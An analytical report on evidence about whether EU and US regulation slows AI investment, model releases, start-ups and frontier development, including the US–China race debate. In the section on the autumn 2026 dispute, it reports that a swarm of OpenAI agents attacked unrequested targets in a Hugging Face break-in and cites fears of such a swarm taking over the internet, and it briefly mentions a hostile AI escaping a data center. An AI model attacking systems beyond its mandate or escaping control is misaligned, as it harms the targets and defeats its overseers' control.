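Vinals Musquera and Brennen claim that uncertainty discourages investment more consistently than rules do. This is easiest to understand with an investment that a company cannot undo. Suppose a start-up can spend €10 million on a product that will bring in €13 million before compliance costs. If compliance will certainly cost €2 million, the company gains €1 million and goes ahead.

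Now suppose compliance will cost either nothing or €4 million, with equal probability. The average is still €2 million, but the company can wait for the regulator to decide and invest only if compliance is free. It then gains €3 million half the time, or €1.5 million on average. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than €500,000. The EU rewarded companies that waited in this way when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

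The GDPR studies partly test whether the main problem was uncertainty or the cost of the rules themselves. The effects of uncertainty should have faded as regulators and large platforms made clear what they expected. American venture investment roughly followed this pattern, and investors who were far away or new to a company pulled back most. The effects of expensive rules should have lasted, and the reduction in stored data did, doubling in the second year.

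We cannot attribute the fall from 26% to 15% to uncertainty and the remaining 15% to the rules, because one-time compliance costs would also fade and some legal questions were still open at the end of 2019. The evidence from the two years before enforcement, when companies knew the text but not how regulators would apply it, is equally ambiguous. The 2025 study found no significant fall in deals during that time, but the earlier study found that deals for consumer businesses had already fallen. Many platforms announced their own compliance plans only around May 2018, so uncertainty for the start-ups that depended on those platforms may have peaked just as the costs began.

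A cleaner test would change how clear a rule is without changing the rule itself. Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite a similar case from American medical devices, where the first device of a new kind takes about a third longer to approve than later ones, but the delay shrinks when regulators publish objective guidance. For AI, researchers could compare companies that train on personal data before and after December 2024, when European regulators clarified the legal basis for doing so.

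Much of the other evidence Vinals Musquera and Brennen offer comes from outside technology, including research on uncertain monetary policy, so their claim is better supported for investment in general than for AI. Uncertainty also did not prevent Anthropic's record share sale five months after the order on Fable 5. A start-up with enough cash for a year would find it much harder than Anthropic to wait for a court or regulator to decide.

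## Whether rules delayed model releases, medical devices and start-ups in Europe

Large developers also delay European releases when the rules there are unclear, usually by launching a finished model in the United States first. Critics say such rules "slow AI down", which can mean that companies release models later in one market, that they take longer to develop them, or that fewer people start AI companies.

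A late release in Europe mostly hurts customers there, and may even help a European competitor such as Mistral while an American rival is absent. Slower development hurts everyone who would have used the model, but it sets Europe back relative to other regions only if the rules burden developers based in Europe more than those elsewhere. A shortage of new companies would do the most to keep Europe away from the frontier. It is also the hardest effect to measure, because there is no record of companies that were never founded.

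### Which models reached Europe late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, provides the best evidence on late releases. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026 and compares European launches with American ones. The numbers of models in the table are calculated from the percentages.

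| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that companies delayed or withheld | 11% (about 41) | 7% (about 26) |
| The same for Meta alone | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay for the model ranked highest at the time | 71 days, for one model's web app | none |

The 71-day delay affected Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Anthropic opened its programming interface in the EU and the United States at the same time, so a software company in Paris could build products with the model from the first day. People in the EU had to wait until May to use Claude's own website.

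Meta sometimes withheld models altogether. Its September 2024 license for Llama 3.2 barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that could process images. This could hurt a European start-up more than the delayed release of a chatbot, because the start-up might have wanted to adapt the model for its own product.

Delays became less common, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. By then the companies had larger legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and regulators had explained more clearly how privacy law applies to language models.

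All of this evidence concerns later release in one market. Delays are measured from the American launch, so a rule that made Anthropic finish a model six months later worldwide would not raise the 11%. The percentage also counts a minor model the same as a flagship, and a short delay the same as a refusal to launch.

The study leaves out many of the products whose late arrival Europeans complain about. A commentator in Fortune (2025) blamed European rules for delays to OpenAI's video generator Sora, Google's Gemini, Meta's assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features. Apple and Microsoft were not among the four companies in the data, so the share for all AI products might be higher or lower than 11%.

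### How much of the delay came from regulation

The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases. That is roughly the sum of the EU and UK cases, so a model that was late in both places evidently counts twice. They attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation:

$$\frac{56}{68} \approx 82\%$$

In nine other cases the main cause seemed to be something else, such as a shortage of compute, missing language support or an unfinished product. That leaves three cases in neither group. If the 82% also held for the EU alone, regulation would have been the main reason for delaying or withholding about 9% of releases there.

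The researchers inferred the causes from public sources and call their attributions tentative. A company that blames privacy law for a late launch may be right, but it is also giving lawmakers a reason to relax the law, and it may prefer that explanation to admitting that it lacks servers. A company can also have both problems, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have launched on time under a looser law. I therefore trust the number of late releases more than the 82%.

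Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially when companies trained models on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text models, perhaps because faces and voices easily identify people. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act, or any law other than data protection law, had caused a delay. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the eight-year period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The researchers warned that enforcement could still create obstacles (Figueiredo 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*).

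*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) goes beyond the study's data by presenting it as evidence that privacy rules are stalling AI adoption. The researchers measured when models became available, and people may be slow to adopt a model that is already available. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, says more narrowly in the same article that policymakers should take delayed access into account when they design AI rules.

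### The same privacy law in Britain

Britain has nearly the same privacy law as the EU, yet about 15 fewer models were released late there. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models.

Meta's plan to train AI on public posts is the clearest example of a delay. Meta announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead in Britain, about eight months before it did so in the EU. In *AI at Risk in the EU*, Arnal contrasts Britain's quick decision with the contradictory interpretations of national regulators in the EU, and blames the delay on how the EU applies the law rather than on the law itself.

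This partly supports the view that uncertainty does more damage than the rules do. The comparison is far from controlled, because the EU has many more languages and an additional law on the largest online platforms, the Digital Markets Act. And 7% of releases were still late or missing in Britain, so clearer guidance would probably not have removed all the delays.

### Launches since the summer of 2026

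Nobody has yet published a similar count for releases since August 2026, when enforcement of the AI Act's duties for model providers began. The evidence from individual launches is mixed.

Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on July 8 without making it available in the EU, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The launch came less than a month before enforcement of the AI Act began, so the company may have been worried about the Act. Privacy law is at least as plausible a reason, since the Irish regulator had been investigating Grok's training data since April 2025. The GovAI study did not cover the company.

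Meta, which had the worst record in that study, released its most capable model, Muse Wonder, in October. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, describes a narrow launch through Meta's programming interface, its coding tool and the paid version of its agent. For Constantin, the main question for Europe is whether Meta will publish the model's weights, which it has not decided. But the AI Act's exemption for open models excludes those with systemic risk, so it would probably help Meta little with a model that really matches ChatGPT and Claude.

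Companies can also avoid a delay by launching before their paperwork is complete. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin looked for the training-content summaries that the AI Act requires. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that even the published ones had obvious gaps. Most developers named Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, without giving the version they used, and none listed the websites they had crawled themselves. If the Commission starts to insist on complete summaries, complying could take companies longer than it has so far.

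American restrictions have also caused delays recently. In June, two weeks after the export order on Fable 5, OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States (Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026)). The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after the first selected partners did (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)). GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

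### AI in medical devices

Medical devices offer another test, because public registers make approvals easy to count. In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) compared the periods before and after the announcement of the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. Their six years of data included approvals of AI-enabled devices, patent filings and venture capital for health AI companies.

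The researchers found no lasting, statistically significant change in any source except the OECD data, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed. That difference may predate the announcement, so it is weak evidence that the Act had an effect. The number of approved medical devices in the EU did not change significantly, although earlier research had suggested that it would.

A result that is not significant can still hide a moderate effect. Suppose regulators approve 100 devices a year, or 300 in the three years before the announcement. Chance alone makes such counts vary, and the difference between two three-year totals has a standard deviation of

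$$\sqrt{300 + 300} \approx 24.5$$

Researchers usually call a change significant when it is about twice that large, which here means 49 devices, or 16%, so they would probably miss a fall of 10%.

The timing also makes the AI Act's effect harder to isolate, because a new EU law on all medical devices, the Medical Device Regulation, began to apply in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the Act. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* describes a severe shortage of capacity to approve devices under that law, and cites anecdotal reports that manufacturers had begun to seek American approval first. Such a shift would have made the AI Act look more harmful than it was. Graham and Nur Akcan still found no significant fall in approvals, which is mildly reassuring about the AI Act, unless rapid progress in medical AI hid any damage. More generally, Azamatov, Sadenova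 and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, call the ways in which new rules affect innovation and market access "poorly specified".

The study has a measure related to each of the three kinds of delay. Approvals reflect release in one market, patents reflect development, and venture capital helps new companies get started. But the study can show only how companies reacted to the prospect of the AI Act, because the Act's rules for AI safety components in medical devices will not apply until August 2028. The costs of complying with those rules may be quite different from the costs of anticipating them.

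### Are fewer people starting AI companies?

The number of new AI companies in the EU fell behind the American number after the AI Act was proposed in April 2021, as one would expect if the proposal had discouraged founders. The comparison uses the same difference-in-differences method as the GDPR studies.

The assumption of parallel trends is especially hard to defend here. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the people best placed to start companies around it mostly lived near OpenAI and its investors. An American boom in new AI companies would have widened the gap even without any change in European law. A more convincing test would compare European start-ups whose products the draft classed as high-risk with those whose products it barely regulated, because both groups would have faced the same investors and the same competition from California.

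The 23% fall in American-led first investments after the GDPR remains the better evidence on new companies, but it does not measure how many were founded, because a company may exist without an investor.

Surveys taken before the AI Act became law at least show what founders and investors expected. appliedAI surveyed 113 start-ups and 15 venture capital firms. Whittaker reports in *EU AI Act* that at least 33% of the start-ups' systems might count as high-risk, compared with the 5% to 15% the Commission had assumed. If the start-ups were right, the law would have imposed its heaviest duties on at least twice as many companies as planned. However, they were judging a draft, and lawmakers later added exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk.

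KI Verband, the German AI association, says investors were moving toward low-risk uses of AI and, to some extent, toward other kinds of start-ups and other continents. The survey covered only 15 firms, so one investor's answer shifts a result by almost seven percentage points. The association also argues that exemptions for small companies do not help much, because a start-up that plans to grow has to build for the full rules from the beginning or redo its work later. That is a good argument against relying on size thresholds, at least for companies that expect to cross them within a few years.

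### What small technology companies report

The most quoted recent survey was published in October 2025 by the trade group ACT (The App Association). The polling firm TechnoMetrica questioned more than 1,000 small technology companies in the EU, Britain and the United States. Of the European and British developers, 58% said that regulation had delayed their launches. More than a third had removed or weakened features to comply, mostly because of data handling and safety checks (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*).

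In the United States, which has no general AI law, 44% of developers also blamed regulation for delays, though most called the delays moderate. If European companies complained only as often as American ones, the European rate would still be about three-quarters of what it is. The difference of 14 percentage points is therefore a better starting point than the full European rate for estimating the effect of Europe's stricter rules.

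Chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point difference. With 250 developers in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine points. The choice of respondents is a bigger concern, because ACT's summary gives neither the number of companies per region nor how TechnoMetrica found them. ACT campaigns against the laws it asked about and gets much of its money from Apple, which has fought the Digital Markets Act. One company quoted in the results complains about missing Apple features.

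Six in ten European and British companies also reported delayed access to frontier models. That sounds incompatible with the 11% of releases that came late, but the two figures can both be right. If a company wanted eight models, and each had an independent 11% chance of being late or missing in the EU, the chance of at least one problem would be

$$1 - 0.89^8 \approx 61\%$$

ACT's answers mostly concern small companies that build applications. They are evidence about when those companies could get a model or launch a product, but they provide little evidence about how fast anyone develops frontier models.

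The cost estimates are much less reliable. The App Association calculates that a 12-month delay in access to AI models costs a typical company about $313,000 in lost savings. It starts with annual operating expenses of $1.75 million and multiplies them by the share of companies that save money with AI, the share that face delays, the part of the savings that supposedly depends on the delayed models, and the part that companies cannot recover in other ways:

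$$\$1.75\text{ million} \times 0.85 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.70 \approx \$312{,}000$$

The calculation treats all of a company's expenses as if AI could save them, but the median saving in the same survey was 8.9%. Multiplying by that figure as well reduces the loss to about $28,000 for a 12-month delay, and from $78,000 to about $7,000 for a three-month delay. ACT adds $31,000 to $62,000 in lost revenue, assuming that companies that lose clients lose 5% to 10% of their sales. Correcting the savings lowers its estimate of the total annual cost per company from $109,000–$375,000 to $38,000–$90,000.

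## Whether regulation explains Europe's small number of frontier developers

Late launches and compliance costs matter to European customers and start-ups, but they do not by themselves explain why Europe has so few frontier developers. Draghi (2024), a former president of the European Central Bank, lists accumulated regulation among the main causes of Europe's weakness in technology in *The future of European competitiveness*, a report for the European Commission. Bradford (2024), the legal scholar who named the Brussels effect, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* that digital rules get too much of the blame. Politicians who quote the two usually understate how much they agree.

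### How rules could add up

Draghi counts about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Many of these laws prescribe business practices in advance to prevent possible harm. National authorities also add requirements to EU law, so a company that has satisfied the regulator in one country may have to start again in the next.

The argument depends on the combined burden of many laws rather than on any single one. A founder who spends two weeks a year complying with each of ten laws loses 20 weeks of work on the product. Because this burden is greatest for small companies, Draghi concludes that some young ones may choose not to operate in the EU.

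The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, makes a similar argument using a broader count. The EU passed about 13,000 legal acts from 2019 to 2024, compared with about 3,500 in the United States, and the committee believes that compliance diverted money from innovation. The comparison is poor because it leaves out US state laws, which make up most American AI law, and includes many routine EU measures that are irrelevant to AI companies.

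Draghi treats regulation as one of several causes, and not the first. His chapter on innovation begins with Europe's old industries. Carmakers have dominated Europe's top three companies by research spending for two decades, while the top spenders in the United States shifted from car and drug companies to software and hardware companies, and then to digital services. Public money is also scattered. The EU's main fund for radically new technology had €256 million in 2024, compared with $4.1 billion for DARPA, the American military research agency. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* recounts that US Vice President JD Vance told the EU in 2025 that its digital rules had made it "late to the race" in AI. His explanation leaves out the many other causes Draghi lists.

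### What else could hold a company back

Bradford's alternative explanation has four parts, the first of which is Europe's fragmented market. A company in Copenhagen that wants Spanish customers has to deal with another language and different consumer and tax rules. If it stores goods in Spain, it also has to register there for value-added tax. Each new country adds a fixed cost, which the company has to recover from fewer customers than a Californian company gains by expanding to the rest of the United States. In 2015, only 4% of the digital services that people in the EU used came from another member state.

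Fragmentation is a smaller obstacle for a general-purpose model than for most products, since the same model can answer in Danish and Spanish. It is a larger obstacle for a company that builds medical AI, because hospitals in different countries keep different kinds of records. Bradford also uses fragmentation to defend laws like the GDPR, since without it the 27 EU countries would probably each have their own privacy law. This is a fair point, but Draghi's complaint that countries add their own rules suggests that companies have not received the full benefit of a common law.

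Shallow capital markets matter because a young company has little that a bank would accept as security. In the 1990s, banks provided between 32% and 48% of European venture capital, but no more than 23% of American. American pension funds became major venture investors after the government relaxed their investment rules in the late 1970s. By some estimates, the money in venture funds then rose tenfold within a few years. European pension funds still face tighter limits on investments they cannot sell quickly. European start-ups fall further behind American ones in later, larger funding rounds.

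Draghi thinks that companies' weak growth prospects are partly a cause of low venture investment, as well as a result of it. A company that expects to sell in only a few countries expects to grow less, so it asks investors for less money. If he is right, a larger supply of venture capital would help less than its supporters hope until the market becomes easier to enter.

Harsh bankruptcy law deters people from starting a company. Founders often use savings or personal credit before they raise venture capital, and in some countries they remain liable for the debts for years after a failure. The OECD found the personal cost of failure to be lowest in the United States, Canada and Turkey, and among the highest in the Czech Republic, Sweden and Portugal. American law also makes it easier for a failing company to keep trading while it reorganizes its debts. The EU adopted a directive with a similar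 aim in 2019, but national laws still differ.

The evidence on whether strict bankruptcy law deters entrepreneurs is mixed. A comparison of the United States with ten European jurisdictions found that severe personal insolvency law discourages people from starting risky businesses, but Bradford also cites a study of a Finnish reform that found no relationship. People who can raise hundreds of millions for a frontier developer rarely depend on personal loans, so bankruptcy law probably matters more for the many small companies that might grow into a large one.

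Finally, Europe recruits fewer talented foreigners. High salary thresholds and national differences have limited the use of the Blue Card, the EU's work permit for skilled migrants. European start-ups have also offered staff a smaller share of the company, partly because of tax. German law, for example, could tax employees on stock options before they had earned anything from them. In 2019, two-thirds of the 50 AI start-ups that Forbes considered most promising in North America had at least one immigrant founder, and 72% of those founders had come to the United States to study. Ali Ghodsi went from Sweden to Berkeley in 2009 for what was supposed to be a year, but stayed and co-founded the data and AI company Databricks.

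Bradford plausibly explains how each factor would hold a company back but does not measure how much each contributes. Bradford also accepts that the list is incomplete. The article is a legal scholar's argument, so it needs some statistical support.

### What 4.7 million patent applications can test

The most ambitious test so far is *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper from the London School of Economics. It uses 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to compare inventions in three fields before and after a major EU measure. The Green Deal in the table is the EU's climate program, announced in 2019.

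| Measure | Patents counted | Years compared | Growth in the EU | Growth in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Privacy and security technology | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | 22.6% | 47.4% |
| Green Deal | Climate technology | 2016–18 and 2019–21 | 20.2% | 3.2% |
| AI Act | Core AI methods | 2016–20 and 2021 | 97.9% | 78.6% |

European patenting did not fall in absolute terms in any of the three fields. That rules out a collapse, but it is a weak standard in fields that were growing everywhere. Judged by the American trend, as in the studies of GDPR and venture capital, European privacy patents fell short by

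$$1 - \frac{1.226}{1.474} \approx 17\%$$

Tomić and Dragičević reply that the missing patents were mostly of low quality. When they count only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, European growth is 71% and American growth 44%. But this filter may measure international cooperation more than quality, since it includes a team from Paris, Munich and Amsterdam but excludes an equally good team from Boston, Austin and Seattle. Tomić and Dragičević also compare the EU with a weighted mix of the United States and Japan that had followed a similar path before the GDPR. Privacy technology's share of European patents was 4.6 percentage points lower than this comparison predicted, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

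The AI Act result is very weak evidence, because the only year after the "shock" is 2021, when the law was still a proposal without duties for general-purpose models. Tomić and Dragičević find that AI patents rose along with the number of EU policy documents on AI, and suggest that companies were responding to the EU's commitment to the field. A simpler explanation is that AI was growing quickly, which gave inventors more to patent and officials more to write about.

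The paper also disputes the idea that Europe loses its AI talent to America. In 2022, European applicants filed the equivalent of 98 AI patents by inventors living in the United States, and American applicants filed 77 by inventors living in the EU. But these figures classify inventors by where they live, so they count a French researcher who moves to San Francisco as American and miss the kind of emigration that worries Draghi and Bradford.

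### Two percent of which gap?

The paper's most quotable result is that regulatory stringency explains about 2% of the gap in research intensity between the EU and the United States. Research intensity is spending on research and development as a share of GDP. Tomić and Dragičević used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how six factors relate to it. In a standard decomposition of this kind, a factor's share of the gap is

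$$\text{share} = \frac{b \times (X_{US} - X_{EU})}{R_{US} - R_{EU}}$$

where *R* is research intensity, *X* is the factor, and *b* is the estimated change in *R* when *X* rises by one unit. A factor gets a large share only if the two economies differ on it and it is closely related to research spending.

Fragmented capital markets were assigned 51% of the gap, the mix of industries 48%, public research spending 34%, venture capital 12% and market size 8%. Regulation was assigned 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0% to 9.7%. The gap was 1.40 percentage points of GDP in 2023, so regulation would account for about 0.02 points of it, and for less than 0.14 points at the top of the interval.

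These shares add up to about 155% because the factors are correlated and the method cannot fully separate them. They are better read as a rough ranking than as parts of a total.

A more serious problem is that the paper measures regulation with an OECD index of product market regulation, which covers matters such as state ownership, licensing and barriers to new competitors. The index does not measure how strict the GDPR or the AI Act is. The 2% is therefore evidence about general barriers to competition, and newspapers should not quote it as the effect of digital law.

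Regulation may also act through the other factors. Strict rules could discourage investors, which would show up as weak venture capital, or keep new industries small, which would show up in the mix of industries. If regulation caused a fifth of the 60 percentage points the paper assigns to those two factors, its share would rise from about 2% to about 14%. The paper neither establishes nor rules out the one-fifth figure.

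Even a perfect decomposition of differences in research spending would not explain why Europe has so few frontier AI developers. South Korea and Israel both spend a larger share of GDP on research than the United States does, and neither has a frontier developer. Research spending also covers fields such as medicines and car engines. A frontier developer needs an enormous amount of money in one company, which a national average does not measure.

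### The gap is older than the laws

Europe was behind the United States in building large internet companies long before it adopted the GDPR. Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, and no European company matched them. Bradford points out that Europe regulated the internet lightly at the time. EU law from 2000 protected platforms from any general duty to monitor what users posted, much as American law did, and the Commission did not open its first antitrust investigation of Google until 2010. OpenAI was also founded before the EU adopted the GDPR and, later, the AI Act.

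Research spending fits this account. According to Tomić and Dragičević, European companies' spending on research in digital services stayed between 15% and 18% of the American level from 2010 to 2022, with no visible change when GDPR enforcement began.

The legal scholars Anupam Chander and Tal Zarsky argue that American companies benefited in the early years from privacy law weaker than Europe's 1995 directive. Zarsky writes that if the whole world had followed the directive, "we might not have had Facebook, Gmail, or Amazon". Their argument is most plausible for companies that earn their money from targeted advertising, and it matters for AI because Google and Meta now spend that money on chips. But even if old rules helped create the gap, relaxing the current ones would not transfer those chips or profits to Europe.

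The dates also do not rule out the possibility that later laws widened the gap. Draghi reports that Europe's share of global technology revenue fell from 22% to 18% between 2013 and 2023, while the American share rose from 30% to 38%. Tomić and Dragičević describe the growth of the gap in research intensity as gradual, but in their figures the gap was 0.82 percentage points in 2005, averaged 0.80 in 2015–17 and reached 1.22 in 2019–22, after the GDPR took effect. Between the last two periods, American research spending rose from 2.78% to 3.41% of GDP, while European spending rose more slowly, from 1.98% to 2.19%. An American boom explains the wider gap at least as well as a European law does.

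### Strict and lenient places

If regulation were the main cause, lightly regulated rich countries should do better than strict ones.

| Place | Rules on AI developers | Leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | More AI laws than any other US state; duties on frontier developers since January 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
| China | Approval process for public chatbots since 2023 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others |
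| France | GDPR since 2018; AI Act duties for models since 2025 | Mistral |
| United Kingdom | Privacy law close to the EU's; no AI act | Google DeepMind, under American ownership |
| Japan | AI law without penalties for companies; permissive copyright law | None near the frontier |
| Canada | A general AI bill lapsed in January 2025 | None near the frontier |

The table does not show fewer frontier developers where regulation is heavier. Two of the more heavily regulated places have several, while Japan and Canada have none. Britain has lighter AI rules than France but no independent developer as prominent as Mistral. In Tomić and Dragičević's data, AI patents grew by 51% in Britain and 87% in the EU, even though the two had nearly the same privacy law and the AI Act did not yet exist.

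Canada is also a useful test of Bradford's explanation. Some of the pioneers of modern neural networks worked in Toronto and Montreal. Canada's personal bankruptcy law is among the most lenient, and Bradford praises its immigration policy. But it has a much smaller home market than the United States and much less capital. This suggests that market size and capital matter more than bankruptcy law and immigration policy, at least for frontier models.

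Such comparisons cannot prove that regulation has no effect. Suppose that light rules double a medium-sized country's chance of having a frontier developer from 5% to 10%. Among five such countries with light rules, the chance that none has one is still

$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

A handful of countries is therefore too few to detect even a doubling. California and China also had strong technology companies before they regulated AI, and might have had more frontier developers with fewer rules. The comparison is good evidence against the claims that strict rules always keep developers away and that light rules are enough to attract them, but it doesn't show how many companies a particular rule prevented.

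### Labor and insolvency law are regulation too

A defender of the regulation argument can accept nearly all of this evidence and still object to Bradford's conclusion, because bankruptcy law, immigration law and limits on pension funds are all government rules. Bradford excludes them by using "digital regulation" to mean measures that target technology companies or greatly affect how they operate. The article also lists flexible American labor markets as an advantage, and labor law is one of the most important kinds of regulation any European company faces.

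Labor law can discourage risky projects more than safe ones. Suppose a company can spend €30 million on a team for a year, with a one-in-five chance of earning €200 million and otherwise nothing. On average it gains €10 million. If dismissing the team after a failure costs another €15 million, that adds an average cost of €12 million, and the company now loses €2 million on average. A safer project, such as improving an existing product, with the same team and a 90% chance of earning €40 million would still gain €4.5 million on average after dismissal costs. The company therefore improves its existing products, which is close to what Draghi describes in European industry.

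Some evidence suggests that such rules reduce innovation. Bradford cites the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, who studied French companies with close to 50 employees, the size at which many labor rules begin to apply. These companies held back from innovation because growth would have brought them under stricter rules. The economists estimate that this reduced innovation across the French economy by a little over 5%. That effect is significant, but far too small to explain a difference of several frontier developers to one.

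In one respect, general business law is a better explanation than digital law of where companies locate. Labor, insolvency and tax rules mostly depend on where the company and its staff are, so a founder can avoid Europe's by starting in California, whereas the GDPR and the AI Act apply to companies elsewhere that serve European customers. European digital rules can still put local start-ups at a disadvantage, because most companies sell at home first and so have to comply while they are small.

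If the broader definition of regulation includes securities law and investor protection, regulation could explain much more than 2% of the gap in research spending. National differences in these rules contribute to capital-market fragmentation, which was credited with the largest share of the gap, and repealing the AI Act would not remove those differences.

Labor law is probably less of a burden for a frontier developer than for a carmaker, since compute costs more than staff. It may matter more for large European companies that could have moved into AI and paid for other developers' compute, as Google and Microsoft did. But Britain also weakens the broader argument, because it has more flexible labor law than France and, by Bradford's account, the most developed capital markets in Europe, and DeepMind's founders still sold to Google.

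## Whether rules at home would hand the lead to a rival country

In Europe, the worry is that rules keep frontier developers from emerging. The United States already has such developers, and American opponents of regulation worry that rules would give China the lead. Their case, often called the race argument, has four steps: regulation slows developers at home, developers in the rival country do not slow down, the rival therefore takes the lead, and losing the lead does more harm than the regulation would have prevented. If any of these steps is false for a particular rule, the argument fails against that rule.

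### The dispute of autumn 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, started the latest round of this debate in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that such a swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

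Republican leaders replied by pointing to China. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on two television programs the next day and said companies were responsible for making AI safe, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, citing Chinese competition, according to a Washington Post report that Saunders links to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they create but also thought it important to stay ahead of China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, praised Trump's instincts on the subject.

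Vice President Vance had already made this argument in February 2025, when he told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". But Johnson was attacking a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and an argument against a moratorium doesn't necessarily apply to a safety test.

### Rules that cost money and rules that cost time

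Many proposed rules would hardly slow a frontier developer. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of laws like California's SB 53. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run the kind of safety tests these laws call for, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. The post assumes a company would spend $25 million on the same work, about 0.1% of the $25 billion to $75 billion it gives for training GPT-6. People at AI companies suggested 1% instead, to cover complexity, staff and delay. Outside audits and location checks on chips might add another 1%. A tenfold American lead in compute would then shrink to about 9.8-fold.

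The training cost in that comparison looks much too high, since OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on all its compute in 2026. The blog's conclusion still holds, because $25 million is only 0.05% of that budget. It would be 2.5% of a $1 billion training run, but the annual compute budget is the better comparison because it also covers the research behind the next model.

It also equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a 2% increase in costs uses up

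$$\frac{\log 1.02}{\log 10} \approx 0.9\%$$

of one to two years, or three to six days.

A developer can speed up testing by hiring more testers, but it cannot shorten a mandatory 90-day wait. If the wait delays only a model's public release, the company loses sales but can still use the model in its own research.

| Rule | Main cost | Likely effect on the speed of development |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety plans and report incidents | Staff time | A few days at most |
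| Test for dangerous abilities | Money and some compute | Small, if testing runs alongside other work |
| Get approval before public release | Lost sales | Small, if the company may use the model internally |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Time | Up to the length of the wait, in every generation |
| Stop training at a capability threshold until safety improves | Time | No fixed limit |

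The argument that rules would hand the lead to a rival country is therefore weak against disclosure and testing requirements, at least for companies of this size. It is worth taking seriously when a law makes developers wait.

### How long a lead survives repeated delays

A simple model shows how much waiting a leading country could afford. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and a rule delays its developers by *d* months. The rival learns from the leader's work, so it also loses a share *s* of that delay. The remaining lead is

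$$L - d(1-s)$$

and the leader stays ahead as long as *d*(1 − *s*) is less than *L*. With a six-month lead, a three-month delay and a rival that loses half as much time as the leader, 4.5 months remain.

If the same rule delays every new generation of models, the lead after *n* generations is

$$L - n\,d(1-s)$$

In the example, the lead falls to 3 months after the second generation and 1.5 months after the third, and disappears after the fourth. With a new generation every six months, this takes two years. A delay that looks harmless for one generation can therefore use up the whole lead if the law imposes it on each one.

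The result depends heavily on the size of the lead, and estimates of it differ. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months, down from a previous 12 to 14 months. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), Amodei believes American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. The table uses the same three-month delay and one-half share.

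| Starting lead | After one generation | After four generations |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months (middle of Asia Society's range) | 1 month | China 3.5 months ahead |
| 6 months (the example) | 4.5 months | Level |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 5.5 months | 1 month |
| 12 months (Amodei's upper figure, in Parekh) | 10.5 months | 6 months |

The model leaves out other factors that change the lead. If American developers gained 1.5 months on China in every generation because they had more chips, the three-month delay would only hold the lead steady. In the model, overtaking is also no harder than catching up. In practice, a rival has less to copy as it draws level, and it then has to make its own discoveries with far fewer chips. The 3.5-month Chinese lead in the table is therefore probably too large, even if the starting gap is right.

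### What a rival can copy

Nobody has measured how much a delay to American models would slow Chinese developers. Anthropic attributes these developers' closeness to the frontier to talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation, which means training on the answers of American models. Anthropic competes with them, so it has an interest in stressing distillation over talent. But if distillation matters as much as Anthropic believes, a delay to American models would also make Chinese developers wait longer for training material. They would still lose less time than the Americans, because their own research would continue.

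Some also claim that certain safety rules would help the United States stay ahead by making its models harder to copy. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. Astral Codex Ten argues that the measures that keep a hostile AI from escaping a data center also keep out Chinese spies. Tags that let governments track chips could also reduce smuggling, which would slow China more than paperwork slows OpenAI.

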